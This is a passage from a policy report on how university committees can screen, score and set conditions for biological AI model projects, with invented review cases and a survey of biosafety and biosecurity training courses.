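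The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to measure directly how concerning AI tools for biology are. They collected more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 at the frontier of capability in detail. They rated 13 of these red, a high priority for reducing risk, and 15 amber, for case-by-case review. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60 per cent of the red tools were open source (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

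The 13 red tools were 23 per cent of the 57 scored in detail, but the researchers deliberately chose advanced tools to score, so that figure does not show what share of all biological models is dangerous. Red tools make up about 1 per cent of all 1,131 tools, and red and amber together about 2.5 per cent. These shares may be too low, because nobody scored the other 1,074 tools in the same detail. The mix of projects would also differ between a university with a large virology department and one that mainly studies crops.

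### A short form for every project

Some participants in the National Academies workshop suggested registering all *in silico* research in advance, even at the lowest level of risk. They did not settle who would keep the register or how to reach people outside institutions. Within a university, a one-page form would be enough for most projects. Nobody has tested the following version:

1. What will go into the model or program, and what will come out?
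2. Are you building on an existing model? Which one?
3. Which datasets will you use, and do they include viruses that infect people, animals or plants?
4. Do any of the data link a pathogen's or toxin's sequence to measurements of what it does?
5. Is the aim to predict or change a trait of a pathogen or toxin?
6. What will you release, and who will be able to use it?
7. Does anyone plan to make the results in a laboratory?

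The fifth question concerns the investigator's aim, and the rest are factual. Investigators can answer "don't know", which should send the project for a quick look. The list includes the release question because, as Candace S.Y. argues, the risk of a biological AI system depends on its capability, who can use it and the possible consequences.

The best-known form of this kind for laboratory work is a free web tool from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, described in *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021). It has 15 questions about the microbe or toxin, the knowledge the research will produce, and the consequences of misuse. Researchers answer yes, no or unknown, with published examples to help them. If any answer is yes or unknown, they should discuss the project with a biosafety officer or similar adviser. If every answer is no, dual-use potential is unlikely but still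 possible. Researchers should repeat the scan when a project changes and before they publish. The website doesn't store answers, so the institution sees the result only if the researcher shares it.

The Dutch team, Vennis and colleagues, drew the tool's questions from existing guidance and asked a committee of researchers and safety experts whether anything was missing or unclear. That is a reasonable check on content and wording, but they report no test of whether the tool identifies the right projects, or whether two people who use it on the same project give the same answers.

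The Quickscan does not suit computational work very well, although it is meant to cover bioinformatics. Most of its questions concern changes to "the biological agent", so someone who has only a dataset could honestly answer no to nearly all of them. The main exception is a question about whether others could misuse the knowledge or technology.

A long form can also produce many false alarms. Suppose each of 15 questions has a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken "yes" or "unknown" on a harmless project. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 per cent. The mistakes would probably cluster in the same projects, which would lower that figure. Even so, every extra question adds some false alarms.

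Hanke and colleagues propose a similar "quick scan tool" for biological AI models that would include scores for risk and benefit. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes plans for a comparable calculator. Developers would enter a model's characteristics and release plans, then receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND does not intend the result to be a safety certificate. An institution that adopts either tool should first try it on projects whose risks the institution already understands.

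### How much work the form creates

A hypothetical university has 400 computational projects a year, of which eight are of real concern. These numbers are invented, though 2 per cent is close to the RAND figures. The form flags 90 per cent of the eight, an average of 7.2 a year. Two reviewers each spend six hours on every flagged project. The workload depends mostly on how many of the 392 harmless projects the form also flags.

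| | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Projects of concern flagged | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Harmless projects flagged | 19.6 | 78.4 |
| Total flagged | about 27 | about 86 |
| Reviewers' time | about 320 hours | about 1,030 hours |
| Share of flagged projects that are of concern | 27% | 8% |

Reviewers would find no additional projects of concern in the extra 700 hours. The added work could also make the reviews worse, because reviewers who find nothing in eleven out of twelve projects may start to skim. A false alarm rate of 20 per cent is quite plausible if the university applies the data trigger literally to everyone who uses a public protein database.

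A quick look before the full review would save much of this time. If a trained biosafety officer spent half an hour on each of the 86 projects and dismissed half the false alarms, the total would fall to about 600 hours, including her 43. She would have to avoid dismissing any of the seven projects that matter.

### How projects slip through

Even if the form catches 90 per cent of the eight projects of concern each year, it misses an average of 0.8 a year, or four every five years. If each project has an independent 10 per cent chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent.

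The form can't flag a project that nobody submits. If two of the eight investigators never fill it in, the form would find 90 per cent of the remaining six, or 5.4 on average, and the university would miss 2.6. A perfect form would still miss two, while persuading everyone to submit the imperfect one would reduce the number missed to 0.8. The university should therefore probably work on reporting before it refines the questions.

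Other projects will change after they pass the form. An investigator might add a viral dataset halfway through, or decide to publish model weights she had planned to keep private. She should have to update her answers when the data, the underlying model or the release plan changes, much as a laboratory scientist goes back to the IBC when she changes the host.

The university would learn more by comparing its register with what its scientists publish than by rereading a random sample of cleared forms. With fewer than one missed project expected among about 373 cleared ones, a sample of 20 would have roughly a 4 per cent chance of including one. Epoch AI used language models to sort through about 34,000 papers for its survey, and a university could search its own researchers' preprints and code in the same way once a year. The search would come too late to change how anyone trained a model,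 but it would show how many projects had gone ahead without a form.

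## Weighing risk against benefit and setting conditions

When the short form flags a project, reviewers have to decide how much harm and good it could do, and what the investigator must change before training or releasing the model. Hanke and colleagues give reviewers a list of questions but no numerical score, because they think experts need more research and data before setting scores or cut-offs. For now, reviewers give a written judgement. The committee's conditions will usually matter more than its rating, since most flagged projects will probably go ahead in some form.

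Ready-made guidance is scarce. NTI (2026) left AI-enabled biological design out of its guidance for funders and promised a separate framework. University forms for laboratory research are a reasonable starting point. Duke's *Risk Benefit Analysis Template*, for example, includes questions that an investigator could also answer about a model: how novel the information is, how the team will share it, and whether it highlights weaknesses in existing treatments or public health systems.

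### Judging the risk

Reviewers can start with the worst thing somebody could plausibly do with a working model. Hanke and colleagues would give a higher risk rating to a model with several capabilities of concern, and to one that could make a human virus more likely to cause a pandemic. It also matters whether the model designs things or only interprets data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group, concentrates on tools that materially help with design, engineering or experiment planning, and leaves aside many that classify or interpret data. The distinction is useful but can blur, as it did when scientists adapted AlphaFold to design proteins.

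Reviewers should next consider how many pathogens the model covers. A model that works across many viruses can be misused in more ways than one that works on a single virus. It may also be mediocre on most of them, so reviewers should ask how well the developer expects it to perform on each group of viruses.

Reviewers then estimate how likely the capability is to emerge. A capability needs only to be reasonably foreseeable to trigger a review, but Hanke and colleagues want the review itself to include a probability. A range with a reason is more useful than a single number. If a reviewer writes "30 to 60 per cent, because two similar models developed it with more data", her colleagues can check those models and decide whether they agree with the estimate.

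A harder question is whether the new model will do more than models that anyone can already download. If it won't, restricting it achieves little. Hanke and colleagues want close review whenever a model could plausibly exceed the state of the art, which it could do in two ways. FAS (2026), an American science policy organisation, describes a meeting where some participants worried about general AI systems that help more people do risky biology, while others worried about specialised tools that let experts do things nobody could do before. A new web interface for an old model could help more people do risky biology without giving experts any new abilities.

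The comparison also goes out of date. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets. A specialised binder model that looked advanced when its developer applied for a grant might look ordinary by the time she finishes it.

However, if every developer can argue that her model is only slightly better than the last public one, a long series of small steps could produce something dangerous without any committee objecting. Participants in the National Academies workshop raised this concern, and one suggested that reviewers assess the steps together. If an earlier study showed how to get from A to B, and the new one shows how to get from B to C, reviewers would ask whether getting from A to C is dangerous.

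Reviewers look at the training data's Biosecurity Data Level, amount, and quality, and at who else has the data. Hanke and colleagues would raise the rating for a model trained on sensitive data that only its developers hold, because nobody else could easily build an equivalent. This is logical, but it gives investigators an incentive to publish the sensitive dataset first, which could lower the model's rating but might do more harm than the model. Reviewers should therefore treat the release of the data as a separate decision.

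The last question is how openly the developer will release the model. The options range from publishing everything to letting a few approved people send queries to a server. Reviewers need to look at the whole release plan, because keeping the weights private offers less protection if the developer publishes the code and all the training data. The release plan is also the part of the project that a committee can most easily change.

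### The RAND and CLTR rubrics

The most developed scoring system is the Global Risk Index, which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) used to rate the 57 advanced tools described in the previous section. They first sorted tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering, predicting pathogen properties, and vaccine design. They then rated how much each of the 57 could contribute to misuse, based partly on which pathogen traits it could alter. Hanke and colleagues describe the scale as running from "very low" to "critical". RAND and CLTR also rated how mature and available each tool was. According to Zakaria, they combined the two ratings to classify each tool as red, amber or in no need of immediate action.

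The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the share of open-source tools among the red ones at 61.5 per cent. The share is high partly because availability counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to be red than an equally capable private one.

The index's creators recommend that developers and funders use the rubrics before they build or fund a tool. Hanke and colleagues point out that the rubrics were made for finished tools and that nobody has yet explored how well they work at earlier stages. The maturity rating is difficult to apply to a proposed model, which has no maturity yet. A committee could rate the model as it would be at release if everything went to plan.

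The index also leaves out benefits, though Zakaria lists cost-benefit analysis among the improvements for future versions. RAND plans to publish summaries from the index's successor, the Risk Index Observatory, on a public website but to reserve detailed assessments for trusted governments. A university committee may therefore learn that a tool is rated red without learning exactly why.

### Judging the benefit

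Hanke and colleagues found no existing method for assessing the benefits of a biological AI model. They suggest adapting a tool for laboratory research that Adeline Williams and colleagues at RAND published in 2025. Its benefit factors include:

- improving existing vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures
- finding new treatments or vaccine targets
- contributing to diagnostics
- early warning and predictive modelling
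- monitoring pathogens

Reviewers consider how the research would affect products reaching the market, how soon it would have an effect, how close the technology is to practical use, and how much better it would be than existing methods. The comparison with existing methods is probably the most useful, because researchers can claim some connection to human health for almost any biology project. A committee learns very little from "This will help vaccine development", but it can ask the vaccine group to confirm a claim like "This will let the vaccine group test 20 strains instead of 200".

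These factors do not suit projects outside medicine. A model that designs enzymes for paper mills would score zero on all five, however much energy it saved. A risk-benefit form from the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) covers agriculture, food security and the economy as well as public health, so reviewers using it would judge such a project more fairly.

Hanke and colleagues also want developers to show a clear, near-term public health use. That is reasonable for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be too strict for one with a small and uncertain risk, because much basic research has no near-term use.

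Reviewers should then ask whether the team could get the same benefit with less risk. UAB's form includes this question. Laboratory scientists might use a weakened microbe. A modeller might predict fewer traits, use less sensitive data or give fewer people access. These changes are often easy to make if someone suggests them before she trains the model.

### What a composite score can hide

Hanke and colleagues eventually want reviewers to combine risk and benefit into a composite score, along with the main qualitative points, but they don't give a formula. The choice of formula matters a great deal. In an invented example, a committee rates two models from 1 (low concern) to 5 (high concern) on each question and adds up the ratings.

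| Question | Flu model on a private server | General protein model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 | 2 |
| Range of pathogens | 2 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 4 | 3 |
| Beyond public models | 4 | 2 |
| Sensitivity of data | 4 | 3 |
| Openness | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** |

The totals are equal, but the models need different treatment. The flu model is safe enough only while it stays on its server. If its developer later posts the weights, its openness rating goes from 1 to 5 and its total from 20 to 24. That increase seems small for a decision that would give everybody permanent access to a dangerous capability.

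Multiplying severity by openness would capture this better. The flu model would score 5 on its server and 25 after release, while the protein model would score 10. But this formula ignores the other four questions and ranks the protein model as riskier until the flu model is released. Neither formula is correct, because the numbers only label ordered categories, and the step from 1 to 2 may not mean as much as the step from 4 to 5.

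Subtracting risk from benefit can also give a project with a lot of both the same net score as a project with hardly any of either, even though the first needs careful conditions and the second needs none. The people who benefit may also be different from the people at risk. Participants in the National Academies workshop wanted reviewers to consider whether a project would affect some groups much more than others, and a single score cannot show that.

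Candace S.Y. describes risk tiers as a way of coordinating decisions, not as a validated scoring system. It is sensible to treat any composite score the same way for now. A committee that uses one should record the individual answers beside it, and could require full discussion whenever severity gets the top rating, whatever the total. It should also rate each project twice, first as the investigator proposed it and then with the conditions in place. Otherwise, a low score might mean either that the model is harmless or that the committee is relying on a safeguard.

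### The conditions a committee can set

Little evidence supports most of these conditions. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes practical steps against AI-enabled biological threats as underdeveloped, and Hanke and colleagues call for rigorous studies of whether the measures work.

**Leaving data out of training** is the condition best supported by evidence, but the committee has to ask for it before the model is trained. ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on virus-related benchmarks because their developers left out viral data. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this as early evidence that such data is important for dangerous capabilities. The benchmarks don't measure how much harder leaving out the data makes it to misuse either model in practice.

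The burden falls on scientists who study viruses for good reasons, and Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the workshop that the company would reconsider the question for future models. For a model unrelated to viruses, the burden is close to zero. Developers can also penalise a model during training for learning harmful sequences, or try to make it "unlearn" them afterwards, but Hanke and colleagues consider unlearning less well explored and probably less robust.

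Users can undo some safeguards on open models after release. A committee that relies on such a safeguard should therefore ask whether it would still accept the release if the safeguard failed.

**Managed access** keeps the model on a server and limits who can use it. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose three elements, which NTI summarises as risk levels, tiers of access, and ways of verifying that users are legitimate. As the risk rises, the developer checks identities more strictly and runs the model in a more secure computing environment. The developer can also block particular requests, as Google DeepMind explored doing for a small number of viral proteins on its AlphaFold Server.

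Companies have shown they can run restricted services. Google DeepMind, for example, limits AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers. It is much harder to establish whether this prevents misuse, and an approved user can still leak code or data. Jamie Yassif told the workshop that independent academics and small start-ups cannot afford such systems and that government funders would have to help. If a committee requires a doctoral student to use managed access but doesn't offer her a server, it has in effect told her not to release the model. In that case, it may be enough for her to keep the weights private and share them with named collaborators.

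**Secure research environments** go further. Researchers send their code to a protected computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before anything leaves. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues take these as proof that the approach can work at scale without making the data useless, but they note that none of them involves training large AI models, which would need far more computing power. They would also forbid anyone to take out the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

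Staged release gives a few partners access to a model first and widens access later, because a committee cannot recall a model once it is open. The stages are only useful if someone examines what happened in the first before approving the second.

**Limits on published detail** can cover code, methods or test results. In *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026) warn that detailed safety test results showing what a model can do might help malicious people choose which model to use. They suggest publishing general performance and giving sensitive results only to vetted people. However, scientists without access to those results cannot fully check the work.

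**If-then commitments** tie a later decision to a test result. Hanke and colleagues give the example that if tests show a model can predict viable, high-fitness variants of viruses outside its training data, its developer will offer it only through managed access. Such commitments suit uncertain projects because reviewers don't have to guess at a capability that someone can measure in six months. Each commitment needs a named test, a person to run it, an agreed consequence and a threshold, without which the developer has promised only to reconsider. Finding a good test may be the main obstacle, since Aveggio and colleagues report that developers cannot yet reliably compare biological tools' capabilities.

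**Refusal** is the last resort. Hanke and colleagues reserve it for a model that would greatly help people cause harm, has few benefits, and would remain too dangerous under any available safeguard. Even Sofroniew and Anthony Gitter, who both argued for openness at the workshop, agreed that some research should not go ahead. A committee can also approve a model but refuse its release, which participants thought should be decided separately. This would suit a model useful to one vaccine laboratory and hardly anyone else.

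### Follow-up and the hand-off to the laboratory

An approval should list the events that send a project back to the committee. These should include the changes that already require an updated short form and the result of any test in an if-then commitment. The most important check comes just before release, while the committee still has some influence over what happens. A biosafety officer could do this check quickly by comparing the final data list and release plan with the approved versions, and could clear the release herself if nothing has changed. Workshop participants warned that reviews modelled on laboratory work could be too slow for computational research, and a committee that meets once a month should take this warning seriously.

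Conditions should also loosen when the reasons for them disappear. If public models come to match a restricted one, the restriction mostly inconveniences honest users. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift data controls for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly can then save lives. Every restriction should have a review date, or it may last for years because nobody remembers to end it.

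A computational project becomes a laboratory project when someone decides to physically make a design. Under the July 2026 policy, the federal definitions apply at that point, and an IBC reviews the physical work as usual. The IBC will do this better if it knows where the design came from. When the microbiologist registers the phage that her colleague designed, he could attach a page giving the model and its version, what he asked it for, what he expects the phage to do, how confident he is, and which natural phages it most resembles. The last item gives reviewers something familiar to compare the new phage with.

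Aveggio and colleagues want software to record some of this automatically, including the user's inputs and the time of use, and suggest that DNA suppliers could use the record when they screen orders. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose such a system and recommend that DNA suppliers' consortia test it voluntarily. They also want policymakers to work out how to govern it before anyone invests more in the technology. An IBC may therefore not see such a record for some time, but the page of notes is enough within one university.

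Reviewers should be wary of a proposal to make a dangerous design just to check whether the model was right. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that government facilities could do some risky tests under strict controls. An ordinary university should ask researchers to test a harmless substitute instead.

Laboratory results can also be used to train the model further. If the microbiologist measures how well 50 designed phages kill bacteria and her colleague trains the model on the measurements, he has a new dataset and probably a more capable model. This hardly matters for phages, but for a virus that infects people, the new data could move the project up several data levels, so the computational reviewers should review the project again.

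### Three invented cases

The hypothetical committee from earlier in this report, with its bacteriologist, virologist, bioinformatician and retired software engineer, has brought in a biosecurity consultant. It has three flagged projects to review.

| | Enzyme design | Epidemic forecasting | Flu traits for vaccine planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible misuse | Minor | Minor | Severe |
| Range of pathogens | None intended | Several, but it cannot alter them | Flu only |
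| Likelihood of a capability of concern | Very low | Very low | High, since it is the aim |
| Beyond public models | Only for these enzymes | Perhaps a little more accurate | Possibly |
| Data | Public proteins, some of them viral | Hospital admissions and travel | Public sequences and unpublished measurements |
| Planned release | Open weights | Open code | Open weights and data |

**The enzyme model.** A team wants to design enzymes that break down wood fibre so that paper mills can use less energy. The team will fine-tune a public protein model on a large public database and post the weights. The short form flagged the project because the database contains viral proteins and the investigator answered "don't know" to the question about toxins.

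The benefit is economic and environmental, and the risk is very small. The biosafety officer wants the team to remove viral proteins and known toxins from its data, which would take an afternoon. The bioinformatician objects that the public model the team is building on was already trained on viral proteins, so removing them now would change almost nothing. She is probably right. The committee approves the project with open release and recommends filtering the data but doesn't require it. It also reminds the team to register any enzyme it makes, because enzyme dust can give factory workers asthma, which is a more realistic danger than any posed by the model.

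A public health group wants to build a model that predicts flu admissions in each county three weeks ahead, using past admissions, school calendars and travel data. The investigator answered yes to the question about predicting a pathogen's traits because she thought its spread counted as a trait. The model contains no biological sequences and can't be used to learn how to change a virus. It could forecast several diseases, but this isn't alarming because any harm from misuse would be minor.

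The forecasts have a clear near-term benefit because hospitals could use them to arrange staff and beds in advance. Reviewers should still ask how much better they would be than existing forecasts. The public health official worries that the results will show which hospitals would be overwhelmed first. The software engineer replies that health departments need open code to find mistakes in it. The committee approves open release of the code and the county forecasts, but asks the group not to publish a ranking of individual hospitals by how soon they would be overwhelmed. It leaves the privacy of the travel data to the ethics board.

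The project must come back to the committee if the group adds viral genomes to predict how fast a new variant will spread, because that would be a capability of concern. The request would probably arrive during an outbreak, when the forecasts are most valuable and reviewers have the least time. The committee therefore agrees in advance that the biosafety officer and two members can review it within 48 hours.

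A laboratory wants to build a model that predicts which circulating flu strains will escape immunity from earlier vaccines and infections, to help health agencies choose strains for the next vaccine. It plans to train the model on public sequences and its own unpublished measurements, then post everything with the paper.

The virologist would approve the plan as it stands. She argues that public models already make similar predictions and that restrictions would hurt small laboratories in poorer countries most. The consultant would prefer to refuse it, because the unpublished measurements are what other developers lack. Their disagreement depends largely on whether the model will outperform public ones, and nobody can know that before training.

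The bioinformatician asks whether vaccine planners need a model that evaluates hypothetical strains. They mainly need to rank strains that surveillance has already found. A service that accepts only those strains would keep most of the benefit and be less useful to anyone who wanted to design a new strain.

The committee approves training in a secure environment, with these conditions:

- The laboratory will not post the weights or the unpublished measurements.
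- Three vaccine groups may use the model through a server that accepts only strains from surveillance.
- The paper will report overall accuracy and leave out predictions for individual mutations.
- An outside team will compare the model with public ones before anyone else gets access. If it is no better, the committee will consider wider release. If it is clearly better, or works on viruses outside its training data, access will stay as it is.
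- The committee will look at the restrictions again after 12 months, and sooner if the laboratory wants to add another virus.

The virologist may still think this is too strict, and if the comparison finds nothing new, she will have been right. The delay would then have kept other flu researchers from using an ordinary model for up to a year. If the consultant is right, posting the weights would have been an irreversible mistake, which is a good reason to start with the server. The case for refusal is weaker, because the model has a clear use and the server removes much of the risk. The university will have to pay for the server, so the committee should find out whether the university is willing to do so before writing the approval letter.

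## Training materials that exist now

Committee members and biosafety officers can choose from many courses on containment and several on how people might misuse biology. Professional associations have started to offer sessions on AI, but these mostly teach safety staff to use chatbots in their work. The main American courses do not appear to teach a reviewer to read a proposal for a biological AI model and decide what to do about it. The nearest substitutes are a case study about a flu model and a course on interpreting the output of DNA screening software, both free.

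### Basic training

NIH offers IBCs a self-assessment tool, answers to common questions about meetings, and a template for minutes on its website. These help a committee run its meetings properly and document its reviews under the current Guidelines. The Guidelines deal with physical material, so a committee could follow all of this advice without having a member who can understand a model description.

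Many institutions buy basic training for committee members from the CITI Program. Each module is a text followed by a short quiz, and people can typically finish the training in less than a day, according to Liberty University's *IBC Training Resources*. CITI Program's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Member Training* includes modules on human gene transfer and dual-use research of concern, but institutions choose which modules to require. College of Charleston's *CITI Program Training* lists five compulsory modules for committee members: an overview, laboratory-acquired infections, risk assessment, medical surveillance and the NIH Guidelines. The dual-use module is optional, and there is no module on computational research.

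CITI Program's *Biosafety and Biosecurity (BSS) Comprehensive* series includes the committee course and a dual-use course. Adding CITI's full biosafety series to a subscription costs government and non-profit institutions $1,080 a year per site, and companies $1,200. An individual can take *Basic Introduction to Biosafety* alone for $110. *Biosafety Officer Training*, for new officers, costs $249 per person. A course for committee chairs covers how to run a meeting and guide the review of a protocol. The *Biosafety and Biosecurity (BSS) Advanced* series, for more experienced staff, has courses on subjects such as nanotechnology, animal work and shipping.

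The Pirbright Institute, a British centre for research on animal viruses, offers online training for biorisk advisers, the rough equivalent of American biosafety officers. Participants take a virtual tour of high-containment laboratories and join two live discussions. The topics range from genetic modification to waste management but do not include computational research.

### Courses on AI

ABSA International offered biosafety professionals a two-hour introductory webinar on AI (2025) and a second two-hour webinar, *AI‑Enabled Lab Safety* (2026). Imke Schroeder of UCLA taught both, and each cost $175 for members and $265 for nonmembers.

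The 2026 webinar covered using chatbots to identify the separate hazards in a laboratory procedure, draft operating procedures and summarise incidents. Participants were to practise writing prompts and checking the answers. An officer who took both webinars might write better risk assessments for a laboratory, but she would not have practised deciding whether a colleague should release a model's weights. Looking for a chatbot's mistakes does at least give people some sense of how models fail.

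Other sessions have a similar emphasis. In 2026 ABSA International also advertised a session on using generative AI to make images, audio and video for safety training. BBP, an association of Belgian biosafety professionals, lists an online introduction to AI's uses and limits in managing biological risks under *Past events & courses*. A regional symposium in April 2026 was more relevant to reviewing AI research. Its programme, posted by ABSA International, included a talk on how AI changes dual-use research and one on the rules for screening DNA orders.

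ABSA International's (2026) calendar for December 2026 to August 2027 lists no course on reviewing computational research. The five courses in December cover risk assessment, laboratory emergencies, running a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory, and buildings. An eight-hour course typically costs $795 for ABSA members and $995 for non-members, so sending all six people on the hypothetical committee would cost at least $4,770.

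ABSA also awards two credentials, for registered (RBP) and certified (CBSP) biosafety professionals. Holders can earn points towards renewal by taking courses. The two-hour AI webinar was worth 0.25 points and the eight-hour course on laboratory emergencies is worth 1 point, the same hourly rate. A credential is therefore reasonable evidence of experience in biosafety, but it doesn't show whether the holder has studied AI. In its letter to NIH, ABSA warned that some people cannot afford the credentials and that officers in simpler programmes may not need them. It asked NIH to provide accessible, continuing training before any new rules take effect.

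### Courses on misuse

Michael Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that most people who review research at the publication stage "don't know, really, what the concerns are". He wanted institutions to train researchers to recognise security problems before they start work, and to encourage them to red-team their own projects.

The easiest place to begin is probably a free online course from the World Health Organization (WHO). InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research* says the course takes about three hours, requires no previous knowledge and includes case studies with guided questions. The intended audience includes researchers, funders, publishers and people involved in oversight. The course covers the misuse of "emerging technologies", but the description does not mention biological AI models.

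WHO has also produced the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool (BRIET), which countries and institutions can use to assess their own oversight. It provides risk scores and suggests improvements. Participants in a national workshop used it to look for gaps in Malaysia's system, according to WHO's *Malaysia advances responsible use of life sciences through national RULS workshop*. A university could use BRIET to discover that it has no process for reviewing models, but the tool would not help it review a model. The risk assessment checklists and advice on setting up review boards mentioned in WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) may be more useful for that.

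The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American organisation for people who engineer biology, runs *Malice Analysis* workshops, in which scientists look for ways someone could misuse their work. The programme began with support from the US Department of Homeland Security and has one version for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and another for people in industry. The four-hour workshop advertised in *Malice Analysis, University of Washington* combines talks with small-group analysis of the participants' own projects. Participants also discuss how to reduce the risks they find and what to do if they don't know how to proceed.

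The method would work for a computational project if a participant brought one. But EBRC trains scientists to examine their own research, which they understand. A committee member has to examine someone else's, and if she doesn't understand what a model does, she will struggle to think of how someone could misuse it. An institution that wants to host a workshop could ask EBRC to include a modeller in each group.

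There are several other introductions to biosecurity. The University of Bath recommends its online course particularly to biosafety officers and early-career life scientists. The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB) advertised a five-day course in New Delhi for October 2026, *Training course on 'Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity'*, run with the support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has a video series on biosecurity and emerging technology.

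iGEM, the student competition, has biosecurity activities, but taking part is mostly voluntary, as Olsen and Lee (2025), in *Biosecurity & Bioethics Education Resource*, point out. They add that the biosecurity fellowship at Johns Hopkins may suit people building a career in the field better than working scientists. A committee member who reviews a few models a year is unlikely to apply for a fellowship.

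### Practice in deciding cases

Most of these courses raise awareness, which should make participants more likely to notice that a project could cause harm. Reviewers also have to decide whether to approve the project, on what conditions, and why, but much less material gives them practice in this.

The best example for committees is probably a session at a two-day meeting in May 2026, offered at Yale and online. According to Harvard Medical School's flyer, *2026 Harvard Yale Biosafety Symposium*, participants would review mock high-risk protocols in the format of an institutional review entity (IRE) meeting and discuss their risks and benefits. The organisers planned a separate course on AI risks for the day before. The flyer lists "hands-on experience" in reviewing dangerous gain-of-function research, but only "awareness" of AI. A mock protocol for a biological AI model would have given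 participants practice in reviewing AI research too.

ABSA's eight-hour introduction to risk assessment also has a suitable format. Groups work through case studies by identifying the hazards, deciding what else to ask, recommending precautions and presenting their conclusions. The cases concern pathogens and modified organisms, so the recommendations are about containment. Committees can also practise with the Dual-Use Quickscan, although most of its questions assume a physical agent.

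Two free resources include computational material. The first is a set of lesson plans and fictional cases that Olsen and Lee wrote for EBRC. In one case, a postdoctoral researcher called Ariana collects data on combinations of flu surface proteins and trains a model to predict which subtypes the next vaccine should cover. The model works well, but it has identified some uncommon subtypes that could do more harm than past epidemics if they spread. She and her supervisor worry that publishing the model and data could help someone make a dangerous virus.

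The questions cover whether the research is dual-use, whether publicly funded scientists have to share their models, who is at fault if somebody misuses one, and what the reader would do in Ariana's place. A committee could discuss the case in under an hour. Olsen and Lee suggest 10 minutes for reading, 30 to 35 for the questions and 5 to 10 for a closing discussion. They advise facilitators not to cut off a good conversation to get through the list.

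The case is good practice in weighing information hazards and thinking about release. It is less useful for estimating what a model can do, because readers learn only that the model's predictions have been successful, not how much data Ariana has, what public models can already do, or whether her model can assess a virus that does not exist in nature. Two reviewers could disagree about publication simply because they had imagined different models. Olsen and Lee say they do not intend the cases to create experts.

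A longer case begins after a tool has been released. A professor's public website helps people design proteins and produce them in bacteria. A user sends her a polite email about a technical problem, but the details match two warning signs her group built into the software. She knows the warnings can be false alarms, and the user may have a good reason for his request. The case should be useful to committees that approve managed access, because someone will eventually have to deal with an ambiguous request.

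The second resource, the *Biosecurity Sequence Screening Training Course for Bioengineers*, is a set of recorded lectures, exercises and case studies on screening DNA sequences. The contractor Signature Science developed it with Rice University and the software company Aclid. BioMADE, a manufacturing institute sponsored by the US Defense Department, hosted the live course in March 2023. Participants learn to use SeqScreen, a free program that labels what a sequence may do. SeqScreen requires a Linux server, but people without one can work from precomputed results.

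SeqScreen does not rate sequences as safe or dangerous. Krista Ternus, who led the course, explains that this judgement depends on who is using the sequence and for what, so participants have to learn to make it themselves. She says her team released the software openly because they thought it filled a gap for legitimate research, and they expected that a tool that rated threats automatically would have drawn more scrutiny for possible dual use. A committee could use this as a real example of a release decision, although the account comes from the team that made it.

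Ternus, a developer of the course, said in 2023 that she knew of no other course like it. Some of the regulatory material went out of date within months, when the government issued new screening guidance in October 2023. The exercises have probably aged better. They would help an IBC most when it reviews laboratory work with a computer-designed sequence, and much less when it reviews a proposal to train a model.

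### Training for the July 2026 policy

Institutions have until January 2027 to start giving their researchers annual training on dangerous gain-of-function research, but the guidance they need to write this training has been slow to appear. On 28 September 2026, CITI Program offered a free one-hour webinar, *Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which covered the main definitions and how to manage affected research from the proposal onwards. Its written overview also explains the exception for purely computational work. Both are useful introductions for IRE members, but neither could include the agencies' own procedures.

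Institutions should check the version of any older course before assigning it. CITI's descriptions of its dual-use training refer to earlier federal policies. UCLA, which uses the CITI dual-use module for its IRE-related training requirements, describes it as covering Category 1 and Category 2 research, the categories in the policy that the government replaced in July. CITI may have updated the module since then. If not, a researcher could pass the quiz and then apply the wrong definitions in her attestation.

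Better examples may come from practitioners. David Gillum, who studied the practitioners in Reno, and Rebecca Moritz have drafted a white paper on implementing the July policy. They invited biosafety staff and others to suggest edits, examples and tools, according to Pandora Report's *Syria's Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026). The white paper has no official status, but a worked computational case in it would probably reach many of the people who need one.

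### Which skills the materials cover

The table shows how far the main materials cover the five skills that reviewers need for computational projects. "Yes" means people practise the skill on a case, and "partly" means the subject comes up or practice depends on what participants bring. The ratings are rough judgements based on the published descriptions.

| Material | Time and price | Model description | Training data | Capability | Release | Information hazards |
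|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH's IBC resources | Free | No | No | No | No | No |
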